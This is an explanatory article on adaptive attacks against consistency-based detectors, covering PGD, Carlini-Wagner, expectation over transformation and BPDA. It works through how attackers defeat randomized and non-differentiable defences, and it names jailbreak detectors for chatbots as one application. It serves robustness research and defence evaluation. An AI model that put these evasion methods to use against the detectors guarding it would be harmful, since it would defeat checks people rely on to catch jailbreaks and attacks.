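# Adaptive attacks on consistency-based detectors of adversarial and jailbreak inputs

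## What does a consistency-based detector check, and when is an attack on it adaptive?

A consistency-based detector protects a machine learning model by running it on several altered copies of each input and flagging the input if the outputs disagree. Researchers were proposing such detectors for image classifiers by 2017 and have since applied the idea to chatbots. JailGuard, for example, uses it to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse.

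The method is easy to adopt. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) describes a version that works with any pre-trained classifier and needs no retraining. But the method relies on the assumption that attack inputs are more fragile than benign ones, so that a small alteration changes the model's answer on an attack but not on an ordinary input. Good evidence supports this assumption where the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker who does know can search for inputs that are not fragile, and the debate over these detectors is mostly about how often that search succeeds.

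### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

The mathematics is simplest for image classifiers. For example, a neural network can sort the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, into ten classes such as dog, truck and airplane. For an image $x$, the network first computes a raw score for each class. These ten scores are called logits and written $Z(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $F(x)$ that add up to one, and the classifier's label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability.

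An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. To say what "slightly" means, researchers choose a distance and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest distance they allow between the changed image $x'$ and the original. If $y$ is the correct label, the attacker wants an $x'$ with

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad C(x') \ne y.$$

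An $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ lets every pixel value change by up to $\epsilon$. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by about 8 of 256 brightness levels. An $L_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar, though most of the literature uses one.

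One way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that works from gradients alone. It starts from a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD repeats one update:

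$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

Each step changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\alpha$, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value outside the budget. PGD thus searches for the largest loss within that budget. It isn't guaranteed to find the maximum, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

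The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that works. The attacker picks a target class $t$, say "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the distance from the original image. The second is a margin loss, which measures how far the target's logit trails the highest other logit. If the dog logit is 9 and the cat logit is 4, the margin is 5, and the second term pushes the image towards "cat". The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far "cat" must lead before this loss stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$ it stops as soon as "cat" draws level, and the optimizer can then only reduce the distance. With $\kappa = 10$ it keeps falling until "cat" leads by 10. A binary search sets the constant $c$,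 which weights the two terms against each other. If $c$ is too small, the optimizer hardly changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too large, the image changes more than necessary.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes PGD as maximizing a loss within a fixed budget and the Carlini-Wagner attack as minimizing the change to the input. In the forms given here, both need white-box access to the model's parameters and gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs.

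### The check in general form

A detector decides whether to let an input $x$ through. A consistency-based detector draws $N$ transformations $T_1, \dots, T_N$, such as noise, rotation or blur, and runs the classifier $F$ on each transformed copy to get $F(T_1(x)), \dots, F(T_N(x))$. It uses these outputs, and often the output on the original input, to compute a detection statistic $D(x)$, a single number that measures how much the outputs disagree. The detector flags the input if $D(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

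The best-known example is feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. Its transformations reduce the detail in an image, either by allowing fewer colour levels per pixel or by smoothing neighbouring pixels together. A follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives the statistic for a single squeezer:

$$D(x) = \lVert F(x) - F(\mathrm{squeeze}(x))\rVert_1,$$

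the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives an honest photograph 98% dog and 2% cat, and gives the squeezed copy 95% and 5%. The score is 0.06. If an attacked photograph comes out as 90% cat and 10% dog, and its squeezed copy as 20% cat and 80% dog, the score is 1.4. Any threshold between those values separates the two.

Other detectors fill in the same form differently. Bahat and colleagues use horizontal flips and small shifts, and they aim to catch the classifier's honest mistakes as well as attacks. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) edits the style of face photographs and counts how often the label survives: almost always for clean images, and less than 20% of the time for adversarial ones. A close relative leaves the input alone and randomizes the network instead, by switching off random units (a technique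 called dropout). Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the statistic for that detector, which Feinman and colleagues proposed, as

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert F_i(x)\rVert_2^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(x)\Big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the network on its $i$-th random run. This is the variance of the outputs, and it is zero when all the runs agree. The formula works equally well for $N$ altered copies of an input.

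A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so neither is informative alone. Xu and colleagues report that feature squeezing caught 98% of attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at false positive rates of around 5%. At that rate, a service that receives a million benign images a day would raise about 50,000 false alarms. In their study of detectors, Carlini and Wagner ask for the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which is a better test of whether a detector is practical to use.

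### Why the check catches ordinary attacks

Many attacks stop almost as soon as they succeed. The Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ leaves the target class barely ahead, because going further would require a larger change to the image. DeepFool, another minimal-change attack, estimates the nearest point on the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another) and steps just beyond it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical overshoot of 2%. A small change can move an image this close to the boundary back across it. When Carlini and Wagner applied a 3-by-3 blur to low-confidence adversarial examples, it undid 80% of them.

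Closeness to the boundary cannot fully explain this fragility, because PGD keeps raising the loss past the boundary until its steps run out, and its results are fragile too. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Persistent Classification*. They added random Gaussian noise to an image and defined its persistence as the largest noise level up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies kept the image's label. On AlexNet, average persistence fell from 0.0162 for goldfinch photographs from ImageNet to 0.0050 for PGD attacks on them. On VGG16, it fell from 0.0145 to 0.0012. Along the straight line from one goldfinch photograph to its adversarial version, persistence dropped abruptly where the label changed. If the boundary had been flat, points just on either side would have been about equally stable. Bell and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the boundary curves in favour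 of the natural class, so that the adversarial image sits in something like a narrow pocket.

Benign images also lie near decision boundaries. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that for CIFAR-10 test images the boundary stays close throughout subspaces of up to about 50 dimensions, the largest they explored. These are still a small part of the 3,072-dimensional image space. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) similarly describes the misclassified pockets around a natural image as near, but so sparse that random noise is unlikely to land in one. An optimizer finds them because it follows the gradient. A detector's random alterations therefore tend to leave a benign image's label unchanged but move an attacked image out of its pocket. The detector counts any change of label as disagreement, whichever class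 the attacked image ends up in.

### From known attacks to all attacks

The fragility assumption has two halves. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes consistency checks as resting on the belief that a classifier's predictions on natural examples are stable. Anyone can test that half on a pile of benign images, and the false positive rate is the result. The other half, that predictions on attacks are unstable, is much harder to test. Write $A(x)$ for the set of all adversarial examples within the budget around $x$. For the detector to be secure at $x$, it must hold that

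$$D(x') > \tau \quad\text{for every } x' \in A(x).$$

An experiment with existing attacks checks this only for the few members of $A(x)$ that those attacks return. The attacker needs only one member that scores below the threshold. Concluding that "attacks are fragile" because "known attacks are fragile" therefore generalizes from a small, unrepresentative sample to the whole set. The sample is unrepresentative because minimal-change attacks tend to return the points nearest the boundary, where a small alteration is most likely to undo the attack.

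An input can be adversarial without being fragile, even when the attacker isn't trying to evade a detector. Bell and colleagues attacked MNIST networks with a single layer and strong regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small), and found that adversarial images were more persistent than natural ones. In the most extreme case, the average persistence was 1.92 for natural images and 12.22 for adversarial ones. They think this happened because the networks needed such large distortions before they erred that the attacked images landed deep inside the wrong class. I would not rely on this result for realistic networks, which the same attack fooled with much smaller changes. In most of the realistic models they tried, natural images were still more persistent. Carlini and Wagner found a milder version of the effect with the blur filter, which high-confidence adversarial examples could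 survive at about three times the distortion.

### What the attacker knows

In the same study, Carlini and Wagner follow Biggio and colleagues in sorting attackers by what they know about the detector, and match each type of attacker with a test.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Unaware that there is one | Run a strong standard attack on the undefended classifier and count how many results the detector flags |
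| Limited-knowledge | Knows the design and training method, but not the parameters | Train a substitute on separate data, attack the substitute, and see whether the results also work on the real system |
| Perfect-knowledge | Knows the design and the parameters | Write a new loss that covers both classifier and detector, and optimize it |

Knowledge of the detector is separate from access to the model. A zero-knowledge attacker may have every parameter of the classifier but not know that a detector is in use.

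A detector that misses zero-knowledge attacks also fails against better-informed attackers, because they can run the same attacks. Detecting zero-knowledge attacks is much less informative, because the attack inputs were chosen without using the detection statistic $D$, so the optimization did not try to avoid high values of it. Limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers can include $D$ in their objective or accept slightly more distortion for stability, and a zero-knowledge evaluation doesn't measure how much harder this would make their attacks.

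Xu and colleagues measured feature squeezing's detection rates on eleven zero-knowledge attacks, meaning attacks mounted without knowledge of the defence. They argued that squeezing makes an adaptive attacker's task considerably harder, but said they could not guarantee such an attacker would fail, and left the question to future work. Within months, *Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2017 paper on combinations of weak defences, described adversarial examples that the classifier labels the same way with and without squeezing, which keeps their score under the threshold.

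An adaptive attack is designed to use knowledge of the defence it targets. Tramèr and colleagues note that the share of published defences with some adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, but many of those evaluations reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

An attacker with perfect knowledge of a consistency-based detector knows its family of transformations, the number of copies, the statistic and the threshold. Even this attacker usually doesn't know which random transformations the detector will draw when the input arrives, and so has to find an input that evades detection under transformations that have not yet been drawn.

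## How does expectation over transformation make an adversarial input survive random changes?

Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimizes an input's average loss over random transformations instead of its loss on one copy. The resulting input tends to fool a model even under newly drawn transformations. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced EOT to make adversarial examples that work in the physical world, not to evade detectors.

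Earlier experiments had found that adversarial images often stopped working after minor changes in angle, lighting or camera noise. A printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier when photographed almost head-on with a phone, but not reliably from other viewpoints. These results suggested that real systems might be safe. Making an adversarial image work from many viewpoints is similar to evading a detector that checks rotated copies of its input, since a rotated copy of an image is much like a photograph of it taken at an angle.

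### The objective

A standard targeted attack looks for an image $x'$ near the original $x$ that maximizes the probability of the target class $t$. EOT maximizes an average instead:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\log F(T(x'))_t\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[d(T(x'),T(x))\big] < \epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a probability distribution over transformations, $T$ is one transformation drawn from it, and $F(\cdot)_t$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. Suppose the target class is "cat" and $T$ is equally likely to leave the image upright or rotate it by 10 degrees. If the classifier gives an image a 99% probability of "cat" upright and 5% rotated, the average log-probability is about −1.5. An image that gets 80% in both positions has a better average, about −0.22. The logarithm penalizes very low probabilities heavily,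 so EOT favours images that do fairly well under every transformation over images that do very well under one and badly under another.

The constraint limits the average distance between the two images after transformation. This matters when the attacker controls something other than the picture itself, such as the colour pattern on a toy turtle. What counts then is how different the turtle looks, and not how much the pattern file has changed. Athalye and colleagues measured $d$ as Euclidean distance in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match what people perceive, and moved the constraint into the objective:

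$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\log F(T(x'))_t - \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(T(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(T(x))\rVert_2\big].$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the image closer to the original but makes the attack weaker. An attacker who submits digital images can keep the simpler budget $\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon$ and use EOT only for the first part.

### Estimating the gradient

To improve $x'$, the attacker needs the gradient of an average over what may be infinitely many transformations. EOT estimates it from $n$ samples:

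$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\log F(T(x'))_t\big] = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\nabla_{x'}\log F(T(x'))_t\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'}\log F(T_i(x'))_t.$$

The equality swaps the gradient and the expectation. If the list of transformations is finite, the expectation is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. For a continuous range, such as all angles up to 20 degrees, an integral replaces the sum, and the swap still holds under mild conditions on how fast the loss can change. The swap also requires that the distribution $\mathcal{T}$ not depend on $x'$. If a defence chose rotations based on an image's content, changing $x'$ would also change the probabilities of the rotations, which the formula leaves out.

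At each step, the attacker draws $n$ random transformations, applies them to $x'$, and runs the classifier on the $n$ transformed copies. The attacker then backpropagates through both the classifier and each transformation, so that all $n$ gradients refer to the pixels of the untransformed $x'$. For a copy rotated by 10 degrees, this amounts to rotating the gradient back by 10 degrees. The attacker averages the gradients and uses the result to update $x'$. If a transformation has no useful gradient, attackers substitute an approximation (BPDA).

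The sampling error averages out to zero, and its typical size falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples and four times the computation, because each sample needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. A noisy estimate can seriously weaken PGD, which keeps only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1, and individual samples are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single sample then has the right sign 54% of the time, an average of 10 samples 62%, and an average of 100 samples 84%. The attacker can also use few samples per step and take more steps, since errors in successive steps partly cancel.

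Tramèr and colleagues recommend averaging the gradients over several random samples at every step of the attack. The original evaluation of Mixup Inference, a randomized defence, instead ran PGD several times and averaged the finished adversarial examples. They point out that averaging the results of failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. They tested per-step averaging on ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. PGD with one sample per step reduced the accuracy of ME-Net's standard CIFAR-10 model to 35%, and using 40 samples per step reduced it to 15%.

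### The original experiments

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 2D images, using an Inception-v3 classifier. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and chose a random target class for each. Their transformations combined rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, small changes in brightness, Gaussian noise and shifts in position. They then evaluated each adversarial image under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's class 96.4% of the time and the correct class 0.9% of the time. It classified the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

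Next they attacked ten digital 3D models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, with 20 target classes each. Each transformation renders the object with a given surface pattern from a random angle and distance, under random lighting. For a fixed pose, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. They averaged over batches of 40 views and, to save time, reused up to 80% of each batch at the next step. On average, the classifier assigned 83.4% of new views to the attacker's class, but success rates varied much more than for flat images and were far below the mean for some objects.

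Finally, they 3D-printed two objects, adding camera noise and printing errors to the distribution. They photographed each one 100 times from various viewpoints.

| Object and target | Classified as target | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognized unmodified prints of both objects every time. Two objects are a small sample, but the experiment shows that a single fixed pattern can fool a classifier under many conditions that the attacker only roughly simulated.

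### Why fresh randomness does not stop the attack

An attacker can still optimize against a defender who draws new transformations for every input, because the EOT objective depends on the distribution of transformations rather than the defender's particular draws. An attacker who knows that distribution can draw as many samples from it as needed. If $x'$ fools the classifier under 99% of all possible draws, it has a 99% chance of fooling it under the next one, even if the defender makes that draw in secret after the image arrives.

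In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used EOT to attack a published defence by Xie and colleagues. The defence resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros at a random position to 331 pixels, which makes about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had attacked it with a small set of fixed patterns. The resulting images worked on those patterns but not on the rest, which left an accuracy of 32.8%. They called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible, but EOT only needs a sample of patterns at each step. It cut accuracy to 0.0% with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, and they still made it assign every image to a class of their choice.

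The defence of Xie and colleagues only classifies images and doesn't flag any, but an image that gets the same wrong label under ten random resizings would also pass a detector that checked whether those ten outputs agreed. The averaging also works when the randomness is inside the network, as in the dropout detector.

### How far past the boundary must the attacker go?

As a toy example, suppose a detector adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $N$ copies of an image, and passes the image only if all $N$ copies keep its label. An attacked image lies a distance $m$ inside the wrong class, so a copy keeps the attacker's label if the noise pushes it less than $m$ towards the boundary. This happens with probability $p = \Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The image therefore passes with probability $p^N$, which falls as $N$ grows.

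An attack that stops exactly on the boundary has $p = 0.5$, so it passes a check of eight copies only 0.4% of the time. If each copy survives 90% of the time, the attack passes 43% of the time. For the attack to pass 95% of the time, each copy must survive 99.4% of the time, which requires a margin of about $2.5\sigma$. With $N$ copies, the margin required for a 95% pass rate is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.95^{1/N})$, which grows slowly with $N$, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of benign images that the detector would wrongly flag if each of their noisy copies kept its label 99% of the time.

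| Copies | Survival needed per copy | Margin needed | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $1.64\sigma$ | 1% |
| 8 | 99.4% | $2.49\sigma$ | 8% |
| 32 | 99.84% | $2.95\sigma$ | 28% |
| 128 | 99.96% | $3.35\sigma$ | 72% |

Increasing the number of copies from 8 to 32 quadruples the defender's computation, but the attacker's margin has to grow by less than a fifth. The larger number of copies also makes the defender flag far more benign images. Tolerating a few disagreements would reduce these false alarms but make the check easier to evade.

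The example assumes that the noise is independent across copies, that the detector uses only labels, that the boundary is flat on the scale of the noise, and that the attacker can reach the required margin within the budget. If the boundary is flat, the required margin is small. For CIFAR-10 images and noise of $\sigma = 0.05$, a margin of $2.5\sigma$ is an $L_2$ distance of about 0.12, whereas an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 allows changes of up to 1.7 in $L_2$ length. If the boundary curves around adversarial images, as measurements by Bell and colleagues suggest, the attacker may have to go considerably further. On a robust enough classifier, the required margin may be impossible to reach within the budget.

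A high average success rate can still be too low to pass this check. An image that fools the classifier in 96.4% of random views, the mean for Athalye and colleagues' flat images, would get eight independent views past the check 75% of the time. At 83.4%, the mean for their 3D models, this falls to 23%. An average can also hide a transformation that always defeats the attack. If one transformation in fifty always restores the correct label and the attack survives the rest, it succeeds 98% of the time on average, but a detector that includes that transformation in every check will always catch it. Against such a detector, the attacker has to optimize for the worst case over the list, or at least give the difficult transformation more weight.

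An attacker with a copy of the model can estimate $p$ before submitting anything. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use a standard bound for this: to estimate a success rate to within $\psi$ with confidence $1-\phi$, it is enough to draw

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

random transformations. For an accuracy of five percentage points at 95% confidence, that is 738. This is too coarse to tell 95% survival from 99.4%. For half a percentage point, the bound asks for about 74,000, which is still feasible for a small image classifier, because the check needs no gradients.

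### How many samples are enough?

No single number of samples per step suits every defence, because the gradient noise depends on the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found 10 samples per step sufficient against a defence that randomly switches off units in the network. Recent evaluations of purification defences, which clean an input with a generative model before classifying it, use similar numbers. *MANI-Pure* (2025) uses 10 samples per step and *NADD* (2026) uses 20. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses 8, over 20 steps and 240 recordings, as a compromise between attack strength and computation, since every sample requires a full run of the purifier.

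Sampling more transformations usually brings diminishing returns. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that going from 1 sample to 5 made an attack substantially more successful against every defence tested, while going from 5 to 10 added little and took much longer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), which studies attacks that transfer between models, suggests a reason: varied views of the input can steady the gradient, but redundant ones add little.

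Even when an attack stops improving with more samples, a different attack may do much better. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tuned a defence that applies a random sequence of transformations to each image. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy was 89% without an attack and 71% under a baseline EOT attack. When they changed the attack's loss function and optimizer, accuracy fell to 6%. They attribute the attack's improvement to the variance of the gradients. On CIFAR-10, the same changes reduced accuracy only from 34% to 30%.

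DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, may be the hardest case for EOT so far. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) collects three estimates of its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Its developers reported 70.64%, a later evaluation using PGD with EOT and full gradients found 46.84%, and an attack in which the random draws were fixed and known reduced it to 16.8%. Liu and Wei conclude that the randomness hides useful gradients in a way that EOT cannot repair, which qualifies the claim that the attacker needs only the distribution. But the 16.8% figure assumes knowledge that an attacker would not normally have, and an image that beats one known draw may fail on the next. Some of the gap between 46.84% and 16.8% could therefore be protection from the randomness, and some could be the weakness of current attacks,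 but these figures can't show how much is due to each.

Defenders also argue that randomness helps by making attacks take more work. *MOAT* (2026), a defence that resizes images at random, makes this argument about EOT. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject it for attackers with white-box access. They don't consider a defence more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. I think they are right about small image classifiers, where an attacker can manage ten or even a hundred times the computation. The extra samples matter more for black-box attackers, because each one is another query to the service. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attack of 1,000 steps with 10 samples per step needed 10,000 queries, but it still succeeded almost 80% of the time against one noise-based defence. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial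 Attacks* (2023) held the number of queries fixed, so that averaging left fewer steps, and found that EOT could still reduce the effect of randomized defences.

Averaging removes random variation but not a constant bias. If a defence shifts the model's outputs in the same misleading direction every time, averaging more samples gives the attacker a more precise estimate of that direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes such a defence against black-box attacks and reports that it remained effective under EOT, but does not claim that the constant bias was the cause.

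### Transformations the attacker did not plan for

EOT doesn't guarantee that an input will survive transformations outside the distribution the attacker chose. This matters little to an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector, but one who doesn't know which transformations it uses has to guess. The printed turtle suggests that a rough guess can be enough, since Athalye and colleagues modelled lighting and printing only crudely.

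Xu and Singh tested whether training on some transformations helps an attack survive others. They used universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images. A transformed pattern counted as surviving if it still fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of test images. A pattern trained only on simulated fog survived fog 95.2% of the time, but it survived JPEG compression only 3.9% of the time and a mix of rotations, shifts and similar changes 0.1%. Another pattern was trained on random combinations of three generic kinds of distortion, affecting an image's frequencies, geometry and colours. It survived fog 78.8% of the time, JPEG compression 73.3% and the geometric mix 58.3%, without having been trained on any of them specifically. Broad training therefore worked much better than narrow training on unfamiliar transformations, though it worked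 less well on fog than training on fog alone. These results may not carry over fully to detectors, because Xu and Singh transformed the pattern before adding it to the image, whereas a detector transforms the whole attacked image.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives some evidence that attacks on whole images can transfer between defences. It optimizes adversarial images against a simplified diffusion purifier, then tests them on other defences, including JPEG compression, where averaging over five samples clearly helped the attack. Keeping a detector's transformations secret may therefore protect it less than the defender expects, especially if the transformations resemble common ones.

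Athalye and colleagues note that an image generally needs a larger perturbation to survive rotation, shifts and rescaling together than to survive rotation alone. If the allowed perturbation is too small, EOT will not find a working example. The optimization can also become harder. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) restricts its simulated conditions to realistic ranges because overly complex transformations made it difficult to converge. No adversarial image can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, but a detector cannot use that transformation because it would destroy benign images too. The defender has to choose transformations mild enough for the model to keep recognizing ordinary inputs, which limits what an attack has to withstand.

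## How are gradients obtained when part of a defence cannot be differentiated?

EOT averages gradients over many transformations, which helps only if each transformation has a useful gradient. Feature squeezing can round pixel values to a few brightness levels, and rounding has no useful gradient. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD then never changes the image, and the classifier keeps its accuracy under PGD even if many images within the budget would fool it.

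### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call gradients obfuscated when a defence's design makes them absent, random or misleading. They describe three kinds of obfuscated gradient and a remedy for each.

| Kind | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step without a usable derivative, such as rounding, or numerical instability | Substitute a differentiable stand-in when computing gradients (BPDA) |
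| Stochastic | Random transformations, which make the gradient for one draw a poor guide to the next | Average over draws (EOT) |
| Exploding or vanishing | A long chain of computations, along which the gradient grows or shrinks until it is useless | Search over a different set of variables (reparameterization) |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two trained the classifier on adversarial examples (adversarial training), and their claims held up. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

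Developers often obfuscate gradients by accident, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

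Each sign suggests that the gradient attack is performing worse than it should, but a defence that shows none of them may still have obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

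Suppose a defence applies a component $g$ to the image and then classifies the result. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(u, y)\big|_{u=g(x)},$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$'s output pixels with respect to its input pixels. The second factor comes from the classifier and is usually fine. If $g$ rounds its input, $J_g$ is zero, and so is the product. BPDA replaces only $J_g$, in five steps:

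1. Run the real component forwards to get $u = g(x)$.
2. Run the classifier on $u$ and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier to get the gradient with respect to $u$.
4. Multiply by the derivatives of a differentiable stand-in $h$, chosen so that $h(x) \approx g(x)$.
5. Use the result to update $x$, and repeat.

Many defences try to remove an attacker's noise without changing the rest of the image, so their output is close to their input. For these, the identity function $h(x) = x$ is often a good enough substitute. Its derivative is one, so step 4 leaves the gradient unchanged, and the attacker uses the gradient at the processed image to update the unprocessed one. Each update is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more of them.

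### A worked example with rounding

Take an image with three pixels, whose brightness values are 0.48, 0.30 and 0.52. The defence rounds each to the nearest of four levels: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The classifier therefore receives $q = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3)$. Suppose it computes the lead of "dog" over "cat" as

$$1 - 3q_1 - q_2 + 3q_3,$$

which is 1.67 for this image. The attacker wants to make the lead negative without changing any pixel by more than 0.03.

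The true gradient is zero, because none of the three pixels sits exactly on a rounding threshold. If the identity replaces rounding in the gradient calculation, the gradient of the lead is $(-3, -1, 3)$, so the attacker reduces the lead by brightening the first two pixels and darkening the third. After one step of size 0.015, the pixels are 0.495, 0.315 and 0.505. They still round to the same levels, so the lead hasn't changed, but the gradient still points the same way. After a second step, they are 0.51, 0.33 and 0.49. The first pixel now rounds up to 2/3 and the third rounds down to 1/3, the lead falls to −0.33, and the classifier outputs "cat".

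The attacker has to keep the real rounding in the forward pass. Without it, the final image would appear to have a lead of 0.61 for "dog", and the attack would seem to have failed. In a deep network the gradient also depends on where it is computed, so the forward pass matters more. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the stand-in for both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

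The identity function is a reasonable stand-in for rounding because rounded values rise, on average, as fast as the original values. Suppose the pixel values in a large image are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.03, the attacker can push about 9% of them up across one of the three thresholds, and each of these jumps by 1/3. The average change is 0.03, the same as without rounding, but it is concentrated in fewer pixels.

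Real attacks on rounding work the same way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the identity to defeat the reduction of brightness levels and JPEG compression on ImageNet photographs. For thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of on-off switches, they replaced each switch with a ramp. The developers' own attack had left the classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that budget.

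### Components that are also random

Some transformations are both random and non-differentiable. The attacker then draws $n$ versions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ at each step, runs each one forwards, and averages the approximate gradients. With the identity as the stand-in, this gives

$$\nabla_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_u L(u, y)\big|_{u=T_i(x)}.$$

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA with EOT to attack one defence that deletes random pixels and fills them in again, and another that rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs. The developers had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest versions and attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random draws. The attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

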